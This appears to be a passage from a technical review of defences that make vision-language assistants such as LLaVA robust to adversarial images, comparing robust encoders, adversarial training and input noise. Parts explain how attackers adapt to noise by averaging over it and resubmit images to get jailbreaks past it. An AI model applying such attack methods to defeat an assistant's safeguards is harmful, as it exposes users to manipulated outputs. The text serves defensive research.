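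The small size of the gain is unsurprising if FARE's term does most of the work. Trained with that term alone, the encoder averaged 39.2 on captions at 2/255. With the caption term alone it averaged 30.1, and with both 41.5. The paper takes the best value of γ, 0.5, as a sign that the terms matter about equally. But if the vectors have the same scale as those that Schlarmann and colleagues measured, the squared distance under attack is in the tens, while the caption term can't exceed 2.2. (The size of a loss is only a rough guide to how much it changes the weights.)

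Another of the paper's experiments is hard to explain. When training used the least similar caption as the rival, the caption score at 2/255 fell to 6.7, close to the original CLIP's 5.9. According to the paper, such rivals are so easy that the encoder stops learning anything from the caption term. But FARE's term should still have kept the score near 39, unless the experiment left that term out.

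Training on COCO also seems to have weakened both methods on other images. On Flickr30k at 4/255, the COCO-trained FARE scores 16.1 and DAFT 17.3, while Schlarmann and colleagues' ImageNet-trained FARE-4 scored 22.8. The attacks and samples differ, but the clean scores show the same pattern. FARE trained on COCO lowers LLaVA's clean score by 31% on Flickr30k and 42% on TextVQA, compared with 21% and 26% for the ImageNet version. This may be because COCO is much smaller than ImageNet. DAFT lowers the TextVQA score by 44%, so training with captions doesn't seem to preserve the ability to read text in images. The comparison within the paper is fair, but DAFT's advantage over the published FARE-4 is unproven outside COCO.

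### Do class labels help?

Other recent methods use ImageNet's class names, as TeCoA does, and add something to limit overfitting. TGA-ZSR also guides the encoder's attention with text. Liu and colleagues put it into LLaVA and found it about as robust as FARE when both were trained at the same perturbation size, but less accurate on clean questions. Trained at 4/255, it scored 63.1% on clean VQAv2 questions and 31.5% under attack at 4/255, compared with 68.3% and 30.5% for FARE-4.

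PMG-AFT trains on labels while keeping the encoder's outputs close to those of the original CLIP. Its reported results differ between papers. In the revised *AdPO* paper, it does about as well as FARE in LLaVA, scoring 56.1 on COCO at 2/255 compared with FARE's 53.6. In the DAFT paper, it is far behind, at 40.6 compared with 56.9. The most likely reason is the training data, since COCO has only 80 object categories and gives a method that learns from category names much less to learn from than ImageNet does.

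The DAFT paper also claims to show directly that captions are better than labels. When it replaces the caption term with a label term, the average caption score at 2/255 falls from 41.5 to 26.3. But the three averages it gives for this version are identical to PMG-AFT's averages elsewhere in the paper. This version is probably PMG-AFT itself, in which case it differs from DAFT in more than the source of the text.

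### Can these methods be used on newer assistants?

All the scores above come from assistants that use CLIP ViT-L/14. The DAFT paper says its method should work with other encoders but leaves testing this to future work. Liu and colleagues report that they also evaluated AdPO on Qwen2.5-VL, InternVL3.5 and BLIP-2 to show that it isn't limited to assistants built on CLIP. Their main comparison with FARE and the other methods covers only LLaVA-1.5, so it can't show whether AdPO's advantage holds for other assistants.

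The objectives differ in what they would need from a newer assistant. FARE needs only the image encoder and a frozen copy of it, so its developers suggest applying it after the assistant is complete. Its loss acts on the class token, so for an encoder without one, the loss would have to cover the patch vectors instead. Sim-CLIP doesn't need the frozen copy, but without that fixed target, its vectors may drift away from those the language model was trained on.

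DAFT requires a text encoder that shares a vector space with the image encoder. An assistant may no longer have one if its developers trained the image encoder further with the language model, because that training changes the image vectors but not the original text encoder. Training with DAFT would then pull the image vectors back towards captions in the old space, which the language model no longer uses.

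AdPO looks better suited to such assistants, because its losses use only the text that a language model writes. Running that language model takes the most compute during training, but a developer may be able to use a smaller model from the same family. Zini and colleagues noted that the 3-billion- and 72-billion-parameter versions of Qwen use the same encoder. If the weights are also the same, a developer could train the encoder in the small version and then move it to the large one, as Liu and colleagues did when they moved theirs from a small assistant to LLaVA. If joint training has made the weights differ, the developer would have to train the encoder inside the large version or accept a poorer fit.

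## Is it better to retrain the assistant, or to add noise to the image, than to swap the encoder?

Developers who can retrain the assistant can do better than FARE and its successors by building it around an encoder trained on attacked web images from the start. In tests from 2025 and 2026, such assistants were far more robust than LLaVA with FARE-4, and the best of them also lost less performance on ordinary images. Adding random noise to each image needs no training and helps an undefended assistant a good deal, but only if the attacker doesn't fully adapt to it.

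### Why staying close to CLIP might limit robustness

Malik and colleagues argued in 2026 that keeping an encoder compatible with CLIP limits how robust it can become. Their 2025 paper, *Robust-LLaVA*, also attributed limited robustness to FARE's short training and to the unchanged language model, which can't adapt to the new encoder's vectors.

A small example shows how FARE's target could get in the way. Suppose two photographs differ only in some faint lettering on a distant sign, and no pixel value differs by more than 2ε. An attacker with a budget of ε can turn either photograph into the picture halfway between them. The new encoder has only one vector for that halfway picture, but FARE's loss asks for it to be close to the original CLIP's vectors for both photographs. If those two vectors are a distance $D$ apart, the loss for at least one of the photographs is

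$$L_{\text{FARE}} \ge \left(\frac{D}{2}\right)^2$$

whatever vector the encoder produces. An encoder without this target could learn to ignore such faint lettering, whereas FARE keeps pulling the encoder towards a distinction it can't defend. Few ordinary photographs are this similar, though, so the example doesn't show that the effect is large.

The argument also combines three possible causes: the target, the amount of training data and the unchanged language model. Experiments have only partly separated them.

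### Training an encoder on attacked web images

*Double Visual Defense* starts from scratch instead of fine-tuning the original CLIP. As in CLIP's own training, the program takes a batch of $n$ captioned images and learns to match each image with its caption. The difference is that it attacks the images first. Let $s_{ik}$ be the cosine similarity between attacked image $i$ and caption $k$, divided by a learned number that controls how strongly the best match dominates. The loss is

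$$L = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}}}{\sum_k e^{s_{ik}}} + \log\frac{e^{s_{ii}}}{\sum_k e^{s_{ki}}}\right]$$

The first fraction is the probability of choosing the right caption for image $i$ from all the captions in the batch. The second is the probability of choosing the right image for caption $i$. The attack changes the pixels to raise the loss, and training changes the encoder's weights to lower it.

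This training produces an encoder called ΔCLIP. The first half of its loss has the same form as TeCoA's but uses captions instead of category names, so ΔCLIP has to protect much more of the image's content. The training does not keep ΔCLIP close to a frozen copy of CLIP.

The images come from DataComp-1B, a collection of more than a billion captioned web images. Half the captions are the originals, and a model wrote the other half. Most of the training uses small images to save compute.

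| Stage | Image width (pixels) | Budget | Attack steps | Images processed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 112 | 4/255 | 2 | 5.12 billion |
| 2 | 224 | 4/255 | 3 | 512 million |
| 3 | 336 | 8/255 | 4 | 128 million |

ΔCLIP is a ViT-H/14 with about twice as many parameters as the ViT-L/14 in LLaVA. It does best on subjects where FARE-4 is weak because ImageNet has few examples of them. Under attack at 4/255, ΔCLIP classifies car models correctly 88.0% of the time, compared with 12.7% for FARE-4. Although it was trained on web data, ΔCLIP still does poorly on the satellite images of EuroSAT, where it scores 37.8% without an attack, compared with 62.6% for the original CLIP, and 5.0% under attack.

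LLaVA-1.5 trained around ΔCLIP in the usual way scored 76.4 on COCO under the ensemble attack at 8/255, compared with 30.4 for LLaVA with FARE-4. On VQAv2, the scores were 41.1% and 20.7%. On ordinary images, LLaVA with ΔCLIP lost only 0.7 points on VQAv2 compared with the original CLIP at the same resolution, and 1.0 point on TextVQA, the reading test on which FARE-4 does badly.

### A cheap check before retraining

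Training an assistant around a new encoder takes a lot of compute, so it would help to know beforehand whether the encoder is suitable. In *Robust-LLaVA*, Malik and colleagues propose a check that trains only a single linear layer. With $\phi_r$ for the robust encoder and $\phi_0$ for the original CLIP, they look for the matrix $W$ that best converts the robust encoder's vectors into CLIP's:

$$\min_{W} \sum_i \big\|\phi_0(x_i) - W\phi_r(x_i)\big\|^2$$

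Both encoders stay frozen. The researchers then use the converted vectors for zero-shot classification with CLIP's text encoder, while attacking the images with ten PGD steps at 1/255. If one matrix can restore CLIP's ability to match images with texts, the robust encoder must already represent much of the same content in a different arrangement.

The check covered several existing encoders. The two strongest, AdvXL-H and AdvXL-G, were adversarially trained on captioned web images and then on ImageNet. They scored between 40% and 85% on six datasets. A ViT-B/16 and a ResNet-101 adversarially trained only on ImageNet scored below 60% on all six.

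The check correctly ranked the encoders that later went into LLaVA. AdvXL-H and AdvXL-G made LLaVA much more robust than ViT-B/16 did. Malik and colleagues (2026) claim that the check "predicts" which encoders will work, but that is a strong word for a comparison of three encoders. AdvXL-H and AdvXL-G are close relatives, and ViT-B/16, the weak one, is also by far the smallest. They don't report the check for the encoder behind their main results.

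The check favours encoders whose vectors a matrix can turn into CLIP's, so the content of CLIP's vectors is still useful, but a new encoder doesn't have to reproduce the vectors themselves. This suggests putting a robust encoder and its matrix into a finished LLaVA, an experiment neither paper reports. If that worked, a developer could use a web-trained encoder without retraining anything else. The matrix would probably have to be trained on patch vectors, because LLaVA uses those, whereas zero-shot classification uses one vector for the whole image.

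### The 2026 results

The main encoder in the 2026 paper is AdvXLCLIP-L, which was adversarially trained on captioned web images but not on ImageNet. It is a ViT-L/14, the same size as the encoder in LLaVA, so the comparison with FARE-4 is fairer than the one in *Double Visual Defense*. The table gives LLaVA's average scores on two caption datasets (CIDEr) and four question sets (accuracy in percent), for clean images and under the ensemble attack at 8/255.

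| Encoder | Adversarial training data | Captions, clean | Captions, attacked | Questions, clean | Questions, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | None | 100.3 | 1.1 | 54.6 | 0.0 |
| FARE-4 | ImageNet | 87.6 | 13.0 | 48.5 | 14.2 |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet | 54.3 | 7.3 | 36.6 | 10.1 |
| AdvXL-H | Web, then ImageNet | 82.9 | 32.9 | 44.6 | 21.3 |
| AdvXL-G | Web, then ImageNet | 85.7 | 34.4 | 45.8 | 22.4 |
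| AdvXLCLIP-L | Web | 96.1 | 41.6 | 51.9 | 25.9 |

With AdvXLCLIP-L, LLaVA's average for attacked captions is about three times as high as with FARE-4, and its clean average is only 4% lower than with the original CLIP. The assistant is still far from safe, because an attack at 8/255 removes more than half of its caption score and half of its accuracy on questions.

The gain on question answering varies by benchmark. AdvXLCLIP-L leads FARE-4 by 18.5 points on both VQAv2 and OK-VQA and by 10.8 on TextVQA, but trails it by 0.9 on VizWiz. FARE-4's VizWiz score of 23.9% may be unusually high, because it scored 12.4% at the same budget in the 2025 tests.

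### Is it the data, the target or the retraining?

Retraining the assistant makes it possible to use the other encoders, but the extra robustness comes from the encoders themselves. For *Robust-LLaVA*, Malik and colleagues fully fine-tuned the assistant around each encoder. Under the ensemble attack at 8/255, FARE-4 averaged 13.6 on captions and 13.2% on questions, while AdvXL-G averaged 35.1 and 22.1%. These figures are close to those in the table above, so FARE-4 stays far behind even when the language model has had a chance to adapt to it.

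That leaves the training data and FARE's target. Malik and colleagues blame the target, citing a "hard ceiling imposed by CLIP-space compatibility constraints". Results from encoders trained on ImageNet without such a target don't support this. LLaVA is less robust with ViT-B/16, which never had to match CLIP, than with FARE-4, although ViT-B/16's small size may be part of the reason. TeCoA-4 is the same size as FARE-4 and also has no fixed vectors to match. In the tests for *Double Visual Defense* at 8/255, it scored lower than FARE-4 on COCO (25.0 against 30.4) and higher on VQAv2 (22.4% against 20.7%). Sim-CLIP-4, whose loss doesn't involve the original CLIP either, does slightly worse than FARE-4 on average. Dropping the target therefore gains little or nothing when the training images still come from ImageNet.

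The encoders that do much better were all trained on web data, and on far more images than FARE. ΔCLIP's training processed 5.76 billion images, about 2,250 times as many as FARE's. The kind of data also seems to matter. The larger AdvXLCLIP-H averages 44.2 on attacked captions, while AdvXL-H, the same kind of encoder with further adversarial training on ImageNet, averages 32.9. The further training thus made LLaVA less robust, presumably because the encoder lost some of what it had learned from web captions.

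The missing experiment is to train an encoder with FARE's loss on a billion web images. If that encoder were about as robust as AdvXLCLIP-L, staying close to CLIP would not be the problem, and developers could get most of the benefit by simply swapping the encoder. If it were much less robust, Malik and colleagues would be right that staying close to CLIP is the problem.

They also conclude that training on images with text is the critical factor and that scale without text is not enough. Their evidence for the second claim is ViT-B/16, the smallest encoder in the comparison, which was trained only on ImageNet. This can't show what a large encoder would learn from billions of attacked images without captions, and they didn't test one.

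### Attacking the whole assistant during its training

Developers who retrain an assistant can also include attacked images in that training. *Double Visual Defense* does this as its second defence, and Malik and colleagues tried it too. The method resembles the adversarial fine-tuning of an encoder, but the loss now concerns the assistant's answer. For an image $x_i$, an instruction $t_i$ and a good answer $y_i$, the problem is

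$$\min_{\theta} \sum_i \; \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} -\log p_\theta(y_i \mid x_i + \delta, t_i)$$

The attacker computes gradients through the language model and the encoder, as in a white-box attack on the finished assistant. In the main experiments of Malik and colleagues, $\theta$ covers the projection layer and the language model, while the encoder stays frozen. They attack the images only in the second stage of LLaVA's training, using three PGD steps at 4/255.

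This training badly damages an assistant built on the original CLIP. On clean images, its average caption score falls from 100.3 to 54.8 and its accuracy on questions falls from 54.5% to 36.5%. Both are still about zero under the ensemble attack at 8/255. *Double Visual Defense* reports the same failure and describes the result as "a completely crashed model".

A likely reason is that an attack can move the original CLIP's vectors almost anywhere. The language model is then trained on correct answers paired with vectors that represent something else. Since it can't learn to recover the picture from these vectors, it may learn to rely less on the image, which makes its answers worse when the image is clean.

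An encoder that already resists attacks gives the language model usable information about attacked images. With AdvXLCLIP-L, training the assistant on attacked images raised its average caption score on such images from 41.6 to 43.5 and its question accuracy from 25.9% to 30.2%. On clean images, the caption score fell from 96.1 to 92.1 and question accuracy fell from 51.9% to 49.4%. The caption gain is small enough that it might disappear with a different sample of images. The gain on questions is more convincing because all four question sets improved. The extra training therefore adds much less than the choice of encoder, which had already raised the caption score on attacked images by 28.6 points over FARE-4.

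*Double Visual Defense* tested two attack strengths in this training. These are the scores of LLaVA with ΔCLIP.

| Images in the assistant's training | COCO, clean | COCO, 4/255 | COCO, 8/255 | VQAv2, clean | VQAv2, 4/255 | VQAv2, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 120.1 | 100.1 | 76.4 | 74.8 | 59.6 | 41.1 |
| Attacked at 4/255 | 116.6 | 104.4 | 79.8 | 73.8 | 64.9 | 43.9 |
| Attacked at 8/255 | 108.6 | 95.4 | 81.3 | 69.5 | 61.0 | 52.4 |

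Training at 4/255 seems the better choice for most uses. It improves every attacked score in the table and lowers the clean captioning score by 3.5 points. Training at 8/255 greatly improves the VQAv2 score under 8/255 attacks, but LLaVA then captions images attacked at 4/255 worse than it does after training on ordinary images only.

The stronger training is more useful against targeted attacks. At 16/255, an attacker who wanted one of six particular sentences succeeded in 65.0% of attempts against LLaVA with FARE-4, in 20.0% after training at 4/255 and in 3.3% after training at 8/255. Each assistant faced only 60 attempts, so 3.3% is two successes. The images made for the retrained assistants at this budget seemed to show parts of the target sentence as visible writing. An attacker apparently has to start writing the sentence into the picture to control such an assistant, and a person could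 notice that.

At 8/255, the evidence on targeted attacks is inconsistent. In *Robust-LLaVA*, Malik and colleagues counted 9 successes in 75 attempts (12%) against FARE-4 and none against AdvXL-G. In their 2026 paper, they report that targeted attacks on FARE-4 largely succeeded at the same budget. The 2026 tests used a version of FARE-4 trained at a higher resolution, but it isn't clear why that would make such a large difference.

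### Which parts should train on attacked images?

Malik and colleagues varied the stage at which they attacked the images and whether the encoder could change during the second stage. The table gives LLaVA's average caption scores with AdvXLCLIP-L under the ensemble attack at 8/255.

| Attacked images in | Encoder frozen | Encoder also trained |
|---|---|---|
| Neither stage | 41.6 | – |
| Second stage only | 43.5 | 35.1 |
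| Both stages | 42.0 | about 37 |

Attacking images in the first stage as well, when only the projection layer trains, didn't improve captions. It raised accuracy on questions from 30.2% to 30.7%, which is too little to justify the extra compute. Increasing the attack steps from three to five slightly lowered the averages, to 42.7 for captions and 29.8% for questions.

When training on attacked images also changed the encoder, LLaVA did worse under attack than if it had been trained without those images, although its clean scores were slightly higher. Perhaps the encoder loses some of its robustness as it fits the relatively small set of instruction examples. Malik and colleagues conclude that this training works best when the encoder stays fixed.

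*Double Visual Defense* let the encoder change and still gained robustness. It trained the encoder at one twentieth of the learning rate used for the rest of the assistant, which may have been low enough to preserve what the encoder had learned. The encoders also differ in size and training, so the two results don't necessarily conflict.

### Can an assistant keep CLIP and add a robust encoder?

Some assistants use two image encoders at once, each with its own projection layer. This might combine CLIP's reading ability with another encoder's robustness. Malik and colleagues tested the approach in *Robust-LLaVA*. On clean images, adding CLIP to AdvXL-G raised LLaVA's TextVQA score from 24.3 to 46.2.

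Adding CLIP to AdvXL-G improved reading but also brought in nearly all of CLIP's vulnerability to attack. Under a single APGD attack at 4/255, LLaVA's COCO score was 93.2 with AdvXL-G alone but 18.1 with CLIP added. Adding FARE-4 instead gave 64.8, close to the 61.1 that LLaVA scored with FARE-4 alone. The attacker needs to corrupt the output of only the weaker encoder, and the language model can't reliably identify which output is correct.

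### What does retraining cost?

FARE's training comes to about 28 million passes through the encoder, counting every attack step and weight update. The corresponding sum for ΔCLIP has to allow for image size, because a 112-pixel image has a quarter as many patches as a 224-pixel one and a 336-pixel image has nine quarters as many. Counted in 224-pixel images, the three stages come to

$$5.12 \times 3 \times \tfrac{1}{4} \;+\; 0.512 \times 4 \;+\; 0.128 \times 5 \times \tfrac{9}{4} \;\approx\; 7.3 \text{ billion}$$

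passes, or about 260 times as many as for FARE. Since ΔCLIP also has about twice as many parameters, its training took roughly 500 times the compute. By the same rough count, it cost about as much as OpenAI's original training of CLIP. *Double Visual Defense* reports about a week on a TPU v4-512 pod, a large cluster of Google's AI chips.

Most developers wouldn't have to do adversarial pretraining themselves, because they could use published encoders, as Malik and colleagues did. They would still have to train the assistant around the encoder, which the swap avoids. If this training includes attacked images, each attack step has to run through a language model with seven billion parameters, about 23 times as many as ViT-L/14. With three attack steps and one update, every example takes about four times as much computation as in ordinary training. *Double Visual Defense* used 32 graphics processors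 for about a day and a half to train its most robust assistant.

The main obstacle to retraining may be data rather than compute. A swap requires only the assistant's weights, while retraining also requires suitable training data. LLaVA's developers have published theirs, but someone who has adapted an assistant to private data, or downloaded one whose data is secret, may be unable to repeat its training. The same robust encoder can also be used in several assistants, whereas each assistant would have to be retrained separately.

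### Random noise in place of training

The defence that takes the least compute adds a small random number to each pixel value before the assistant processes the image, and leaves all the weights unchanged. Malik and colleagues tested this on LLaVA with the original CLIP, using noise from a uniform or a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution. They report that scores under attack rose from near zero to about the level of robust assistants, while scores on clean images hardly changed.

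This is surprising, because an attacked image also contains only small changes, but the attacker has chosen every one so that together they push CLIP's vectors in a harmful direction. Random changes mostly cancel each other out, so they have little effect on a clean image, yet they can disrupt the combined effect of the attacker's changes.

Measurements by Malik and colleagues fit this account. They compared the vectors of clean and attacked images after LLaVA's projection layer. With the original CLIP, the average cosine similarity was 0.53 without noise and 0.71 with the strongest noise. Noise also moved the vectors of attacked images much further than those of clean ones. With AdvXLCLIP-L after training on attacked images, the similarity was about 0.95 without noise, and noise hardly changed it. Noise thus undoes part of the attack on the original CLIP, but the vectors remain much further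 from the clean ones than with a robust encoder.

In the basic test, the attacker has LLaVA's weights but doesn't know about the noise. Malik and colleagues call this a black-box setting, though the term usually means that the attacker has no access to the weights either. They also tested an attacker who knows about the noise and averages over it. The technique, expectation over transformation, looks for a change $\delta$ that raises the loss $L$ on the correct answer across $m$ random samples of noise $n_j$:

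$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \; \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} L(x + \delta + n_j)$$

Changes that work only for one exact set of pixel values have little effect on average, so the search tends to find changes that survive the noise. Noise substantially improved LLaVA's scores even against this attacker.

Malik and colleagues nevertheless warn that the result doesn't extend to fully adaptive white-box attackers. It is hard to say which attackers count as fully adaptive, because attackers usually adapt to noise by averaging over it, and how well this works depends on the number of samples and steps. An attacker with more time could use more of both. The result therefore suggests only that noise makes an attack require more computation, by an unknown factor.

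Noise and robust encoders gave similar scores under attack, but this doesn't show that they protect equally well, because the attacks on robust encoders used full knowledge of the defence and the basic attack on the noisy assistant did not. In a fair comparison, the attacker wouldn't know about the swap either and would prepare the images on LLaVA with the original CLIP. Such images hardly affected LLaVA with FARE-4. The swap therefore probably protects better than noise against an attacker who doesn't know about the defence, and it keeps some of its effect against one who does.

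Noise also gives less protection when the user is the attacker, because someone who wants a jailbreak can submit the same image repeatedly until the noise fails to block the attack. It works better for an honest user who receives a tampered image from the web, since they usually submit it only once. Noise could be a sensible stopgap for an assistant whose encoder nobody can replace. Adding it to FARE-4 or AdvXLCLIP-L brings smaller gains, since attacks already disturb their vectors less.

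### Changing the prompt

Bhagwatkar and colleagues suggested in 2024 that changing the prompt could make an undefended LLaVA more robust, but they tested this with a single APGD attack. In *Robust-LLaVA*, Malik and colleagues tested the idea against the ensemble attack, and the best prompt raised the COCO score of LLaVA with the original CLIP from 2.0 to only 3.1 at 8/255.

Adding a random sentence before the prompt helped LLaVA with AdvXL-G about as much as it had helped with FARE-4, raising the score from 46.6 to 58.2 at 8/255 and from 76.8 to 87.7 at 4/255. With the original CLIP, the attack destroys the information about the picture, so no change to the prompt can recover it. Malik and colleagues acknowledge that even with a robust encoder, the gain may disappear if the attacker knows the new prompt.
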